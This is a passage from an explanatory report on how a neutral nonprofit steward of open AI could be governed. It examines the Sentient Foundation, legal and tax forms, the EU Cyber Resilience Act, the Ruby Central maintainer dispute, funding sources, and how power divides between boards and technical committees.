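# How to govern a neutral nonprofit steward of an open AI ecosystem

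## What a steward of an open AI ecosystem does

An open AI ecosystem consists of the models, software, data and technical conventions that people can obtain, run and change without asking the makers' permission, together with the people and companies who work on them. A steward is an organisation, usually a nonprofit, that supports and coordinates this shared technology without owning what others build with it. Open-source software has had foundations of this sort since the 1990s, and much of their work is routine, such as holding the trademark, paying for servers and running the conference. Some of the newer AI stewards also want to write safety standards and pay developers, and the developers they pay will often be the ones who have to meet those standards.

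### What the ecosystem contains

An open AI ecosystem centres on model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model gives useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The ecosystem also includes code, such as PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks, and vLLM, a program that serves a finished model to many users at once. Training data is also part of it, though developers release data far less often than weights. Protocols are the agreed formats through which models, tools and applications exchange requests. Most people get all of this from commercial hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, so even an ecosystem with generous licences depends on a few firms' servers.

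An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, run and modify. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code that trains and runs the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. With the weights alone, an outsider can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new examples) but cannot rebuild it or find out what data it was trained on. DeepSeek and Qwen, the Chinese model families that campaigners often cite as open-source successes, are only open-weight because their makers do not release the training data.

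Even with the fuller kind of openness, an organisation needs more to control the AI it relies on. The page introducing the Eclipse Foundation's *Sovereign AI Foundation*, an industry group inside a long-standing open-source foundation, lists portable architectures, clear licensing and provenance, operational expertise, sustainable communities and trusted governance as further requirements. A steward can supply some of these, which is a large part of the case for having one.

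### Why the right to fork limits control

A fork is an independent copy of a project or model that others develop without the original developers' consent. Open licences allow forks by design, and forking is the main check on whoever runs an open project, including a steward that abuses its position. In March 2024, the company Redis put its widely used database under more restrictive terms. About a week later, several outside maintainers continued the last open version as Valkey under the Linux Foundation, with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

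The threat of a fork is limited because a fork takes the code or the weights but leaves behind the name, the download page, the users' habits and any maintainers who prefer to stay. Models are also harder to fork than software. Developers who leave a software project can take nearly everything they need, but those who fork an open-weight model start from the last published weights and must find their own data and computing budget to train a successor.

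Unhappy users do not always fork openly, either. Mark Collier took charge of the PyTorch Foundation in early 2026 after more than a decade with OpenStack, open-source software for running data centres. In *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, Collier (2026) writes that fragmentation at OpenStack "rarely showed up as forks or public conflict". It came from extensions that developers never merged back into the shared code, and from teams that put off upgrades or kept private patches because they feared instability. A steward that watches only for forks will probably notice fragmentation too late.

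Forking also limits a steward's control. The steward cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop anyone from removing a safety feature from their own copy. It has influence because it can withhold money, the use of a name, a place in an official catalogue, or a vote.

### The jobs a steward can take on

A steward's narrowest job is to hold shared assets. It owns the trademark, the domain name and the accounts maintainers use to publish releases, so that no company can take them from the others. PyTorch began at Meta and moved in 2022 to its own foundation, which now also hosts vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray. Rivals will sometimes give assets to a steward because none of them will own it. For example, Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both donated projects to the new Agentic AI Foundation.

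A steward can also bring together organizations that use open AI. Members of the Eclipse group compare how they use it, assess which suppliers they depend on and write guidance together. They may send feedback to Eclipse's software projects and contribute to them, but the group doesn't govern those projects or set their technical roadmaps.

Setting standards is a bigger step, though how much bigger depends on the standard. Willison wanted the Agentic AI Foundation to produce a written specification, with a compliance test suite, for the format in which programs send messages to OpenAI's models, which has dozens of slightly incompatible imitations. A compatibility standard like this is modest and mostly saves developers trouble. A safety standard is a published requirement about a model or developer that someone can check. Applying one may mean declaring a particular team's model unfit, and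 that team will care a great deal about who made the declaration.

Funding gives a steward more leverage than any of this. Current AI, a nonprofit that wants to build a free public alternative to the large companies' models, has $400 million in commitments, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*. Its backers include France, Salesforce and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, so some of its support comes from one of the companies it wants to offer an alternative to.

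The last job is advocacy: persuading governments, companies and the public that open AI deserves their support.

### The Sentient Foundation's combined role

The fullest statement of all this as one organisation's work came on 19 February 2026. In its launch announcement the Sentient Foundation (2026) presented itself as a global nonprofit that would keep artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) open-source, decentralised and aligned with humanity's interests. It promised to act as a "neutral, transparent steward of the open AGI ecosystem", with a mandate in five parts:

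- **Alignment and safety:** establishing standards so that AGI develops with human values and appropriate oversight.
- **Research collaboration:** engaging researchers, universities, thought leaders and governments as ambassadors and advisers.
- **Developer support:** distributing grants to open-source developers worldwide.
- **Governance frameworks:** coordinating inclusive structures for the responsible development of AGI.
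- **Public advocacy:** making the case for open-source AGI at forums such as its Open AGI Summit.

The Foundation's mandate covers every job above except the oldest one, which is holding trademarks, code or models on others' behalf.

The technology comes from a sister organisation, Sentient Labs, which does research and builds products. Its work includes ROMA, a framework for systems that divide a task among several AI agents, and the Dobby family of models. The Foundation describes Labs as the "innovation engine" and says its own role is to ensure that Labs' work serves the broader goal of open, aligned AGI. That is a supervisor's role, but the announcement mentions no powers to carry it out, such as a veto over releases or control of the licences.

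Sentient Labs is a business. ACRA Watch's *SENTIENT LABS PTE. LTD*, a page drawn from Singapore's open company data, lists its registration date as 13 March 2024 and its main activity as software development. Sentient Labs' privacy policy names it as the operator of Sentient Arena, a competition platform with provision for paid services. The World Economic Forum's *Sentient Labs* profile lists two main offerings, a platform for managing a repository of AI components and a blockchain protocol for contracts and exchanges involving those components. The venture investors Founders Fund, Pantera Capital and Framework Ventures co-led an $85 million seed round for the wider project, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI platform Sentient raises $85M co-led by Peter Thiel’s Founder’s Fund* (2024).

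The two organisations also share people. CoinDesk names Sentient's founders as Pramod Viswanath of Princeton, Sandeep Nailwal of the blockchain company Polygon and Himanshu Tyagi of the Indian Institute of Science. *OML*, a 2024 paper by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, lists all three under the affiliation "Sentient Foundation", more than a year before the foundation's public launch in February. Staff and founders of both organisations share one pool of the project's SENT token, according to Coinone's exchange listing document, *센티언트(SENT)* (2026). A pre-launch version of the foundation's homepage, *Advancing open-source AGI*, invited grant applications for 2026 and promoted a network of models and tools that Labs was building.

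Neither the Foundation's launch announcement nor its later homepage gives its legal form, registration number, board, bylaws or the names of any advisers. The announcement has a Singapore dateline, which is weak evidence of where the Foundation is registered. In June 2026 the Foundation said that an advisory council would help set its funding priorities. The Next Web's *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (2026) named no members, and according to a Chinese version of the announcement, 中华网's *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* (2026), the Foundation was still assembling the council. The Foundation may well have a board and sensible bylaws, but these documents don't show who could dismiss its director or who decides when Labs and a competitor both want its support.

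### What "neutral" can mean

A steward is neutral when the same rules apply to everyone and no funder, member or grantee can decide outcomes for the rest. Neutrality involves several commitments, and a steward can keep one while breaking another.

Vendor neutrality is the promise to treat all companies alike, and keeping it takes more than formal rules. PyTorch runs on chips from competing manufacturers, and Collier warns that when performance work, documentation or attention favours one of them, users' choice narrows "even without intent". By that measure the Sentient Foundation has work to do. Its post-launch homepage, *Building the open-source future of intelligence*, repeats the promise of neutrality but showcases ROMA, OML and Open Deep Search, all Sentient's own projects. The foundation also praised Alibaba's Qwen in its launch announcement, and by June Alibaba Cloud was among the supporters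 of its grants programme. This doesn't prove favouritism, but a rule giving rival projects the same prominence, and a record of applying it, would be evidence of neutrality.

Technical neutrality is the promise not to prefer one method over another, and OML ("open, monetizable, loyal") is the hard case for it. According to the crypto research firm Tiger Research, anyone can access and use an OML model, but its builders keep control of it and earn revenue from it. Many open-source developers would say that a model whose builder keeps control after release is not open, since the right to fork exists to end that control. Others would answer that open developers need an income, which ordinary open licences do not give them. If the Foundation ever writes a standard for what counts as open AGI, it will have to rule on an approach that its sister company's founders helped to invent.

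The Sentient Foundation cannot promise neutrality between open and closed AI. Sachi Kamiya, its director of venture and growth, told The Next Web that a few companies were trying to become "the OPEC of intelligence", after the oil producers' cartel. Many respectable bodies take sides on this question. Humanity AI (2026), which opened a $10 million call for grants in September, gives priority to open-weight and open-source models over closed ones wherever a model is central to the proposed work. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a $50 million fund that is "product-agnostic", so its 163 grantees may use any tool or none. The OpenAI Foundation's rule is neutral even though OpenAI sells closed models, which is a reason to judge a steward's rules and its interests separately.

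A body that campaigns for open AI can therefore still claim to be fair between vendors and between methods, just as a chess federation can promote chess and referee a match. The claim is harder to defend when the evidence concerns openness itself. Suppose a steward's tests showed that an hour of fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, and that keeping the weights private would be safest. Staff whose mission is to make open AI succeed would have a reason to doubt that finding or withhold it.

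### The Linux, Apache and Android precedents

The Sentient Foundation cited Linux, Apache and Android as its precedents. All three show that open code can spread across the world, but they have little in common as models of governance.

Linus Torvalds makes the final decision on what enters the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Maintainers of its parts, many of them employees of technology companies, review changes and pass them up to him. The Linux Foundation pays Torvalds and organises many activities around the kernel, but it does not decide what goes into the code. Torvalds keeps his authority only as long as the other maintainers accept it, because they could fork the kernel, meaning copy the code and develop their own version.

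The Apache Software Foundation comes closer to what most people mean by a neutral steward. It holds the trademarks and runs the servers for hundreds of projects. Its members, all individuals, elect the board, and a company can donate but cannot buy a vote. A committee of contributors runs each project. The foundation also declines to pay for software development, so unlike a steward that gives grants, it doesn't have to choose whose work deserves money.

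Android is an awkward precedent for an organisation that wants no single entity to control AGI, because Google stayed in charge of it despite its open licence. Google develops the system (entirely in private since 2025) and publishes the source code afterwards. Anyone may fork it, as Amazon did for its tablets. But Google also owns the brand and the app store, and for years it required phone makers who wanted its apps to promise not to sell devices running incompatible forks. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly over that condition.

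Neither Linux nor Apache grew under a body that both paid developers and judged the safety of their work, so their success is poor evidence that one body can do both.

### Why each added job makes neutrality harder

Each of a steward's jobs gives it someone to please. A steward that holds assets has reason to favor the company that donated them and still employs most of the maintainers. One that convenes members depends on their dues, and one that writes standards depends on the firms that can spare engineers to draft them. One that funds projects wants its grantees to succeed, because their failures look like its own mistakes. One that advocates for a cause wants good news about it.

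The pressures compound when one organisation does everything. If a steward gives a small team $200,000 to build an open model, and a year later the model fails the steward's own safety standard, publishing the result would embarrass the staff who chose the team, annoy the donor who funded the grant and give an argument to the closed-model companies the steward campaigns against. A body that only tested models would have none of these reasons to withhold the result.

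There is still a case for combining the jobs. A steward that funds developers knows them, can pay for repairs as well as report faults, and can help small teams meet requirements that only large companies could otherwise afford. The Eclipse group has no say over any project's roadmap, which avoids most of the conflict but also means it cannot make a project fix anything. The Sentient Foundation has taken the opposite approach. Its sister company builds products that the foundation's safety standards might cover and that its grantees might compete with, a complication that a stand-alone steward would not have.

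## Choosing a legal form and a funding base

A steward's legal form determines who can dismiss its directors, whom it may spend money on and what outsiders have a right to see. Its funding base determines which funders could cripple it by leaving. The two choices affect each other because the most flexible kind of US charity is usually open only to organisations with many donors.

### Who controls each form, and whom it may serve

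| Form | Who controls it | Whom it may benefit | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public charity, 501(c)(3) | A board, which often picks its own successors | The public; private gain must be incidental | Yearly Form 990, with finances and top salaries but not donors' names |
| US private foundation, also 501(c)(3) | A board, often chosen by the founder | The public, with strict limits on dealings with insiders | Yearly Form 990-PF, with grants and large donors' names |
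| US trade association, 501(c)(6) | Its members, usually companies | An industry as a whole, not particular firms | Yearly Form 990, without what each member paid |
| Directed fund inside a larger foundation | Its own board for the budget, the parent's board for legal matters | Whatever its charter and the parent's tax status allow | Only what the parent publishes |
| Swiss foundation | A board bound by the founding deed, under a state supervisor | The purpose in the deed | Board members' names; accounts go to the supervisor |
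| Singapore company limited by guarantee | Members, who appoint directors | The aims in its constitution; charities must serve the public | Annual return and accounts; charities file more |
| Cayman foundation company | Directors, sometimes with a supervisor; it needs no members | Any lawful purpose, or named people | Very little, and no public accounts |

Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), whether it is a public charity or a private foundation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, presumes that a 501(c)(3) is a private foundation unless it fits an exception, and a steward usually qualifies for one through broad public support. The organisation must also convince the IRS that it serves the public, which open-source projects have sometimes found hard. In 2014 the IRS refused charitable status to the Yorba Foundation, a small developer of free desktop software, partly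 because anyone could use its programs for any purpose, including business.

Private foundations face stricter rules because one family or company often controls them. Each must pay out about 5% of its investment assets a year, and the IRS counts money when it is paid, not when it is approved. According to ARDC's *2024 Audited 990-PF (Tax Return) & Financial Statements*, that amateur-radio foundation approved $3.4 million of grants and gifts in 2024 but paid $4.0 million, so the $4.0 million counts towards its 5%. A bigger problem for many stewards is the ban on self-dealing. With narrow exceptions, a private foundation may not buy from, sell to or lend to its founder, its large donors or companies they control, even at a fair price. A public charity may do so at a fair price, which matters if the founder also owns a for-profit AI laboratory.

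A trade association, such as the Linux Foundation, can lobby without limit for its industry, whereas a public charity may lobby only a little and a private foundation hardly at all. Supporters of a trade association get no charitable deduction, though companies can usually deduct most of their dues as a business expense.

A directed fund is the quickest to start, since the parent organization already has lawyers, auditors and a bank account. The Rust programming language has such a fund for its maintainers. *Leadership Council update* (Huss, 2026) describes a Rust project team that works with the Rust Foundation to administer the fund and received $50,000 from the project's Leadership Council to spend on maintainers. People close to the work can thus help direct the money while the foundation handles the paperwork. But such a fund usually has no legal existence of its own, so if these people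 and the parent disagree, the parent's board decides.

Swiss foundations suit founders who want permanence. Nobody owns the foundation, no members can take it over, and the board cannot easily change its purpose, but few people other than the state supervisor can remove a bad board. Cayman law is much looser. A founder can keep the power to appoint and dismiss directors, or let holders of a digital token instruct them, which is why many blockchain projects set up there. Singapore has no separate law of foundations. An organisation that calls itself one may be a registered charity or just a nonprofit company, so an outsider learns little about a foundation from knowing that it is based in Singapore.

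### Why the AI Alliance set up two bodies

The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition founded by IBM and Meta with more than 180 member organisations, announced in June 2025 that it had incorporated as two separate bodies. One is a 501(c)(3) laboratory for research and education, which manages scientific and open-source projects. The other is a 501(c)(6) association for advocacy, policy, technology development and industry standards.

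The Alliance wanted to raise much more money, and it split into a charity and an association mostly because of tax law. Philanthropists and research funders prefer to give to a charity, and many cannot easily give to anything else. But a charity would risk its status if it lobbied heavily or mainly served its corporate members, while the association can do both.

The split does much less to divide control, because an IBM executive and a representative of Meta became founding co-chairs of both boards. The laboratory's board had four other members, from the data company BrightQuery, the web archive Common Crawl, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the university ETH Zurich. The association's board had only two others, from the companies Aitomatic and ServiceNow. IBM and Meta therefore began with half the seats on the board of the body that works on industry standards, and that board had no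 academic or nonprofit directors. Both boards expected to grow. A steward that copies this design to separate advocacy from safety research would need different people on each board as well as a different tax status for each body.

### The public support test

A charity funded mainly by gifts usually proves its public support using the calculation in Schedule A of IRS Form 990. It adds up its support over five years, including gifts and investment income, and then works out how much came from the public. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total, but money from governments and most other publicly supported charities counts in full. If the public share is at least one-third, the organisation is a public charity.

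Suppose that over five years a founder gives $42 million, the amount the Sentient Foundation has promised in grants, and sixteen unrelated donors give $0.5 million each. Total support is $50 million, so the cap is $1 million per donor.

| Source | Given | Counted as public |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | $42m | $1m |
| Sixteen donors | $8m | $8m |
| Total | $50m | $9m, or 18% |

The steward falls well short. Let *x* be the extra money, in millions, that it must raise from donors small enough to stay under the cap. Each extra dollar counts in full and also raises the cap on the founder's gift by two cents, so the steward passes when

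(9 + 1.02*x*) / (50 + *x*) = 1/3,

which gives *x* ≈ 11.2. It needs about $11.2 million more, on top of the $8 million it already has from people other than the founder.

A new charity doesn't have to pass the public support test in its first five years. After that, a charity with at least 10% public support can still qualify if it shows that it keeps seeking money from the public and has other signs of public character, such as a representative board. This steward, at 18%, could try. The IRS also lets charities exclude some unusually large gifts, though a founder's gift is unlikely to qualify. Even if the IRS agreed to exclude it, the steward would narrowly fail. Total support would drop to $8 million and the 2% cap on each donor to $160,000, so its sixteen donors would provide 32% public support, just under the required third.

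The public support test is a decent check on whether a nonprofit depends on a few donors, but it is a weak check on who controls the nonprofit. The IRS counts a donor, close family and companies the donor largely owns as one person, but it could count sixteen firms in the same investor's portfolio separately if the investor held only a small stake in each. A nonprofit can also pass the test while its founder chooses every director.

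### Stewards under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Some duties follow from what a steward does, whatever its legal form. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, created a category called the "open-source software steward". According to a guide by OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security group, Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to give sustained, systematic support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities, and which ensures that those products stay viable. Hosting code, running a development platform and steering a project can all count as support. A directed fund without legal personality could not qualify, so its parent would presumably bear the duties.

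Article 24 gives stewards three duties:

- Write a cybersecurity policy, in a form others can verify, that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities.
- Cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, and give them the policy on a reasoned request.
- Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that the steward is involved in development, and severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for that work.

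Manufacturers must send an early warning of an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also assess risks, show that their products conform, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

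An authority can order a steward that breaks these rules to correct the problem, but Article 64 exempts stewards from the Act's fines. A manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a steward has good reason to know when it would become a manufacturer.

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that responsibility lies with whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases, not with people who only contribute code. Having a donation link does not make a project commercial, even if donations exceed costs, and neither does selling training or support separately. An organisation places software on the market when it charges for it, uses it to make money from other products,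 or effectively requires a donation for access. The same organisation may be a manufacturer for its paid edition and a steward for its free one. OpenSSF adds that a steward that starts selling its software becomes a manufacturer from that point, but does not take on a manufacturer's duties for earlier free versions.

AI stewards may find it harder to tell how the Act applies to them. It treats software as open source only if its source code is publicly available, and it is unclear what that means for a model whose developer releases the weights but not the training code. According to Coinone's *SENT digital asset info*, people can get access to Sentient's models, data and frameworks by staking SENT, that is, locking up some of the project's tokens. Requiring people to stake tokens before downloading a program would look a lot like charging for it, though a service that runs only on remote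 servers would generally fall outside the Act.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also fits poorly with how many open projects work. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that the law is designed for stewards that impose policies on a project, whereas many projects write their own and rely on the steward for servers and coordination. Such a steward may have to answer to the authorities for code it has no power to change. Ruby Central was in a similar position in 2025, though not because of the EU law, and its attempt to gain control went badly.

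### Ruby Central and the removal of its maintainers

Ruby Central is a US charity that runs RubyGems.org, the site where programmers using the Ruby language download packages of shared code. It also paid some of the people who maintained RubyGems and Bundler, the tools that install those packages. Its claim to the tools was doubtful. Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, examined Ruby Central's merger agreement with Ruby Together, which had previously funded the maintenance work, and found nothing that transferred control of the projects. Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025) bases the claim on the charity having managed both tools since the merger.

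Ruby Central's open-source programme was short of money before the dispute. It had not fully raised its $1.4 million budget for 2025, and about 62% of its funding came from grants that were running out. Then Sidekiq, a company with a widely used Ruby product, withdrew funding of $250,000 a year. Sidekiq's founder objected to Ruby Central giving a conference keynote to David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails, whose political writing had angered many Ruby programmers.

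*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* by schneems (2026) is the fullest record of what came next, drawing on access logs and internal messages. Its author, Richard Schneeman, joined Ruby Central's open-source committee shortly after the events, so he is well informed but not independent.

André Arko, a lead maintainer, resigned a paid advisory post in June 2025 over the same keynote but kept his paid on-call shifts. On 25 August he announced rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. The rv team included Samuel Giddins, Ruby Central's departing security engineer. On 26 August Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, told the committee that he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal. On 10 September another maintainer removed three people's administrative rights at Haught's request, then restored them six days later.

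On 18 September the board voted to end Arko's and Giddins's access to the live service and their right to change the code. Haught then removed four people from the shared GitHub account, including two who were not leaving Ruby Central. He had meant only to reduce their access, and apologised the same day. Two other maintainers, Ellen Dash and Josef Šimánek, quit in protest. They and the four Haught had removed started gem.coop, an alternative package service. In October the core developers of the Ruby language took over the repositories.

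Ruby Central cited security and legal duty. The departing pair no longer had contracts but still held powerful access, and membership of the GitHub account also controlled who could deploy changes to the live site. The board said its decision was part of its fiduciary responsibility, the legal duty to act in the organisation's interest. It also worried about Arko's offer to cover on-call shifts for free in exchange for the site's access logs, which contain personal data. Arko says he wanted only information about companies.

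Arko and others reply that Ruby Central could have copied the code and secured its own version. Ruby Central answers that no copy could be the official source while individuals could still publish the official packages. That is a fair point about the packages, but the way Ruby Central carried out the removals weakens its security case. Nearly two weeks after the removals, Arko found he could still get into its cloud account. An independent audit was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed, and Ruby Central has since accepted that it should have engaged the maintainers better.

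### What people allege about Shopify

Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, was one of Ruby Central's main sponsors, and one of its employees sat on the board. In *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*, Drapper, a former Shopify employee, alleges that the company set a deadline for Ruby Central to take control of the code, threatened to withdraw its funding and insisted that Arko be excluded. Drapper relies heavily on anonymous sources. One described a funding offer, made at a conference in early September, that was conditional on removing certain maintainers. Another confirmed that a meeting took place there but could not confirm its agenda.

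The strongest evidence for the allegation comes from Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central board member, who wrote publicly that the organization had to put controls in place by a deadline or lose the money that kept its services running. Dumlao did not name a sponsor. Arko also told Brockmeier that he had heard directly that corporate sponsorship depended on forcing him out.

Ruby Central denies that any sponsor set a deadline and says it set the timetable itself. A former Shopify employee reported that two ex-colleagues told him the company made no threat. Wintermeyer, in *Who owns an open source project?*, calls the reports of an ultimatum unsubstantiated. After interviewing five people who attended the September meeting, schneems concluded that the outcome would have been the same without an ultimatum.

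Haught's message of 26 August shows that he wanted Arko out before the meeting, so the meeting cannot have started the plan. It could still have sped up the plan, and Shopify could have applied pressure earlier. Dumlao's account conflicts with Ruby Central's denial. The board's minutes might settle the matter, but Ruby Central does not publish them. The known sums also weaken Drapper's claim that Ruby Central depended almost entirely on Shopify. Shopify had committed $1 million over four years, an average of $250,000 a year, which is what Sidekiq had been giving. Shopify may have given more in other ways, such as the engineers who Drapper says took over on-call shifts.

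Whoever is right, when a board depends on a few companies for money and keeps the reasons for its decisions private, outsiders will suspect a funder of dictating those decisions. The board will struggle to prove otherwise, even if it is innocent.

### Ruby Central's finances before and after

Ruby Central used to get most of its money from conferences. ProPublica's *Ruby Central Inc*, which compiles the organization's tax filings, attributes all of its $1.8 million revenue in 2019 to the services it provided. The pandemic cut revenue to about $335,000 in 2020. By 2022 contributions made up 62% of the total, and figures in Siviq's *Ruby Central Inc* put their share at 76% in 2024. This shift matters because a handful of sponsors can coordinate a demand more easily than thousands of ticket buyers can.

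Ruby Central's finances at the end of 2024 were weaker than its cash balance suggested. It had $1.27 million in cash, enough for about five months at that year's rate of spending, but owed $913,000, including $630,000 in grants payable. Its net assets were $361,000, or about six weeks' spending. Its finance chief signed the filing on 17 November 2025, two months after the removals, so outsiders could not have used it as a warning.

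In 2026 Ruby Central announced that it was in "real financial jeopardy". Two board members blamed a habit of taking on fixed costs based on hopeful guesses about when money would arrive. The organisation parted with its executive director and finance chief, and board directors took on day-to-day jobs. It also started the Ruby Alliance, whose member companies give money and engineering time while their developers help to set priorities. Shopify has joined, according to Ruby Central's *Shopify Joins the Ruby Alliance*, and Ruby Central says the payroll company Gusto and the consultancy thoughtbot joined earlier. Ruby Central has also won a grant to pay security engineers. Its funding base is now somewhat wider, but the Alliance gives funders an open say in priorities, which Ruby Central says its earlier sponsorship agreements did not.

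### Endowments, membership fees and token treasuries

An endowment is the best protection against funders who want something in return, because the steward already has the money. But it has to be very large. A steward that spends 5% of its endowment each year, a common rate, needs $100 million to support an annual budget of $5 million. The original donor may also have influenced the steward by choosing its first board. If the donor gave shares in one company, the steward's budget rises and falls with the value of that company.

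Membership fees spread the risk among more funders. In mid-2025 Ruby Central considered a business membership at $2,000 to $5,000 a year, and soon afterwards it estimated that roughly 110 supporters would cover its annual goals for operations and maintenance. At those prices it would take between 50 and 125 members to replace Sidekiq's funding, and losing one would hardly matter. But somebody has to recruit the members and persuade them to renew, which makes it tempting to sell a few large memberships that carry more votes. AlmaLinux (2026), a Linux foundation, for example, gives a Platinum member 50 votes and an individual member one.

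Blockchain projects can also fund themselves by creating a token and keeping some of it. The Ethereum Foundation, a Swiss foundation that supports the Ethereum network, holds much of its wealth in ether, the network's currency. *Ethereum Foundation Treasury Policy* (Wang, 2025) sets out how the foundation limits the risk of relying on ether. It aims to spend 15% of its treasury a year and to hold two and a half years' spending in assets valued in ordinary currency. The target reserve is therefore 37.5% of the treasury, and the rest stays in ether. Staff periodically compare the reserve with its target and decide how much ether to sell over the next three months.

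Suppose that the treasury is worth $1 billion and meets its target exactly. Ignoring spending, a change in ether's price has these effects:

| Ether's price | Reserve held | Ether held | Reserve target | Ether to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $375m | $625m | $375m | None |
| Doubles | $375m | $1,250m | $609m | $234m |
| Halves | $375m | $312.5m | $258m | None |

The foundation therefore sells after a rise and does not have to sell after a crash. Spending is the weak point, because the policy also calls for more support during downturns. Even if the board only kept spending at $150 million after ether halved, it would use up 22% of the treasury a year. The foundation plans to cut annual spending to 5% of the treasury over about five years, which would make the money last much longer.

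The policy is weaker on public scrutiny. Directors and managers get quarterly reports on every position, while the public gets an annual summary. The foundation also earns money by depositing ether in lending projects built on Ethereum, so managing its savings requires choosing among the projects it supports. It publishes criteria for those choices, such as open-source code and privacy, and tries to keep its deposits to a modest share of any one project's funds.

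SENT would be a much riskier base for a steward. According to ChainCatcher, the two Sentient organisations' shared team pool holds 22% of the supply, locked for a year and then released over six years. Private investors get 12.45%, locked for a year and then released over four years, and the public sale accounts for 2%. CoinDesk's *Sentient* shows a price of about two cents and a total supply of 34.4 billion, which would make the team's share worth some $160 million on paper. But only about a quarter of the tokens circulate, and daily trading was about $4.7 million. Raising $42 million for grants would mean selling as much SENT as the whole market trades in nine days, and the price would very likely fall long before the sale was complete. The supply also has no upper limit, so new tokens issued as rewards can dilute existing ones.

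Control is also a concern. Holders who stake SENT can vote on treasury spending, the issue of new tokens and protocol upgrades. The team and private investors together hold more than a third of the supply, which could give them a large share of the votes if locked tokens carry voting rights. It is unclear whether token holders' votes bind the Foundation.

The more serious problem is that holding SENT would threaten the steward's neutrality. The Ethereum Foundation exists to support Ethereum, so a stake in ether roughly matches its purpose. That justification doesn't apply to a steward that promises to serve all open AI. If its budget and its staff's savings depended on SENT, every grant to a project outside Sentient's network would help a competitor attract the users who give the token its value.

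### Two warning measures

A board can watch for trouble by tracking the largest funder's share of yearly income and the steward's months of reserves. Months of reserves are the net assets the steward is free to spend, divided by its average monthly spending. Cash is a poor substitute for net assets in this calculation, as Ruby Central's accounts show. A steward that holds tokens should value them at what it could get for them in a quick sale in a bad market.

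Sidekiq's $250,000 was about 8% of Ruby Central's total revenue in 2024 but 18% of its open-source budget for 2025. The second figure is more useful to a board, because Ruby Central could not cancel a conference and spend the ticket income on maintenance.

Losing Sidekiq's sponsorship left Ruby Central about $21,000 a month short. Its net assets at the end of 2024 could have covered that gap for about 17 months if nothing else changed. If the grants that supplied 62% of its open-source budget had ended at the same time, the gap would have been about $93,000 a month, and the assets would have lasted less than four months. The expiring grants were therefore probably a bigger threat than the publicized loss of Sidekiq.

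To survive the loss of its largest funder without cuts, a steward needs enough reserves to cover that funder's share of spending until it finds a replacement. If the funder provides 30% of the budget and the search takes a year, the reserves must equal 3.6 months of total spending. The steward in the tax example, which gets 84% of its money from its founder, would need about ten months.

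## Dividing power among funders, maintainers and the public

Most foundations that look after open technology divide decisions between a governing board and a technical committee. The board controls the budget, strategy and senior appointments, and most of its members represent companies that fund the foundation. The committee decides technical questions, such as which projects to accept. Each project also has maintainers, who can accept changes to it. This arrangement is meant to let companies pay for influence over spending but not over the code. It works less well when the same companies choose the members of both the board and the committee.

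### What a board and a technical committee can do to each other

The PyTorch Foundation divides power in a fairly typical way. Under its charter, which forms part of the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, the governing board approves the budget, elects officers and protects the brand. It cannot change a project's licence, its rules for contributors or the way people become maintainers. A technical advisory council coordinates the projects and recommends which ones need money, but the board decides which to fund.

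The one large exception is that the board can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer if four-fifths of its members agree, which would take eight votes on a nine-seat board. Sponsors could hardly use this power over an ordinary disagreement, but it gives them a remedy if the lead maintainer openly favours one employer, when their only other choice would be to fork the project. However, it may also make the maintainer hesitate to annoy most of the sponsors at once.

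A board can also act more quietly, by leaving a project's test servers out of the budget or setting up a new committee to work on the same problem. The technical side's power is mostly to refuse. At PyTorch, a project gets a seat on the council only if two-thirds of the council and the board both approve. The *Project Lifecycle* of the Academy Software Foundation, which hosts film-making software, similarly requires a majority of both bodies to change the terms on which the foundation accepts and retires projects. Maintainers can also leave and start a rival, as Ruby Central's did.

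Some stewards rely on custom instead of a written ban to keep their boards out of project decisions. The AI Alliance says its boards are "generally not involved" in day-to-day project decisions, which leaves them free to step in when an issue matters enough to them.

As the parent organisation, the Linux Foundation has final authority over the PyTorch fund's money and holds its trademarks. Any change to the charter also needs the Linux Foundation's approval, even after two-thirds of the board has voted for the change.

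### Who holds the seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

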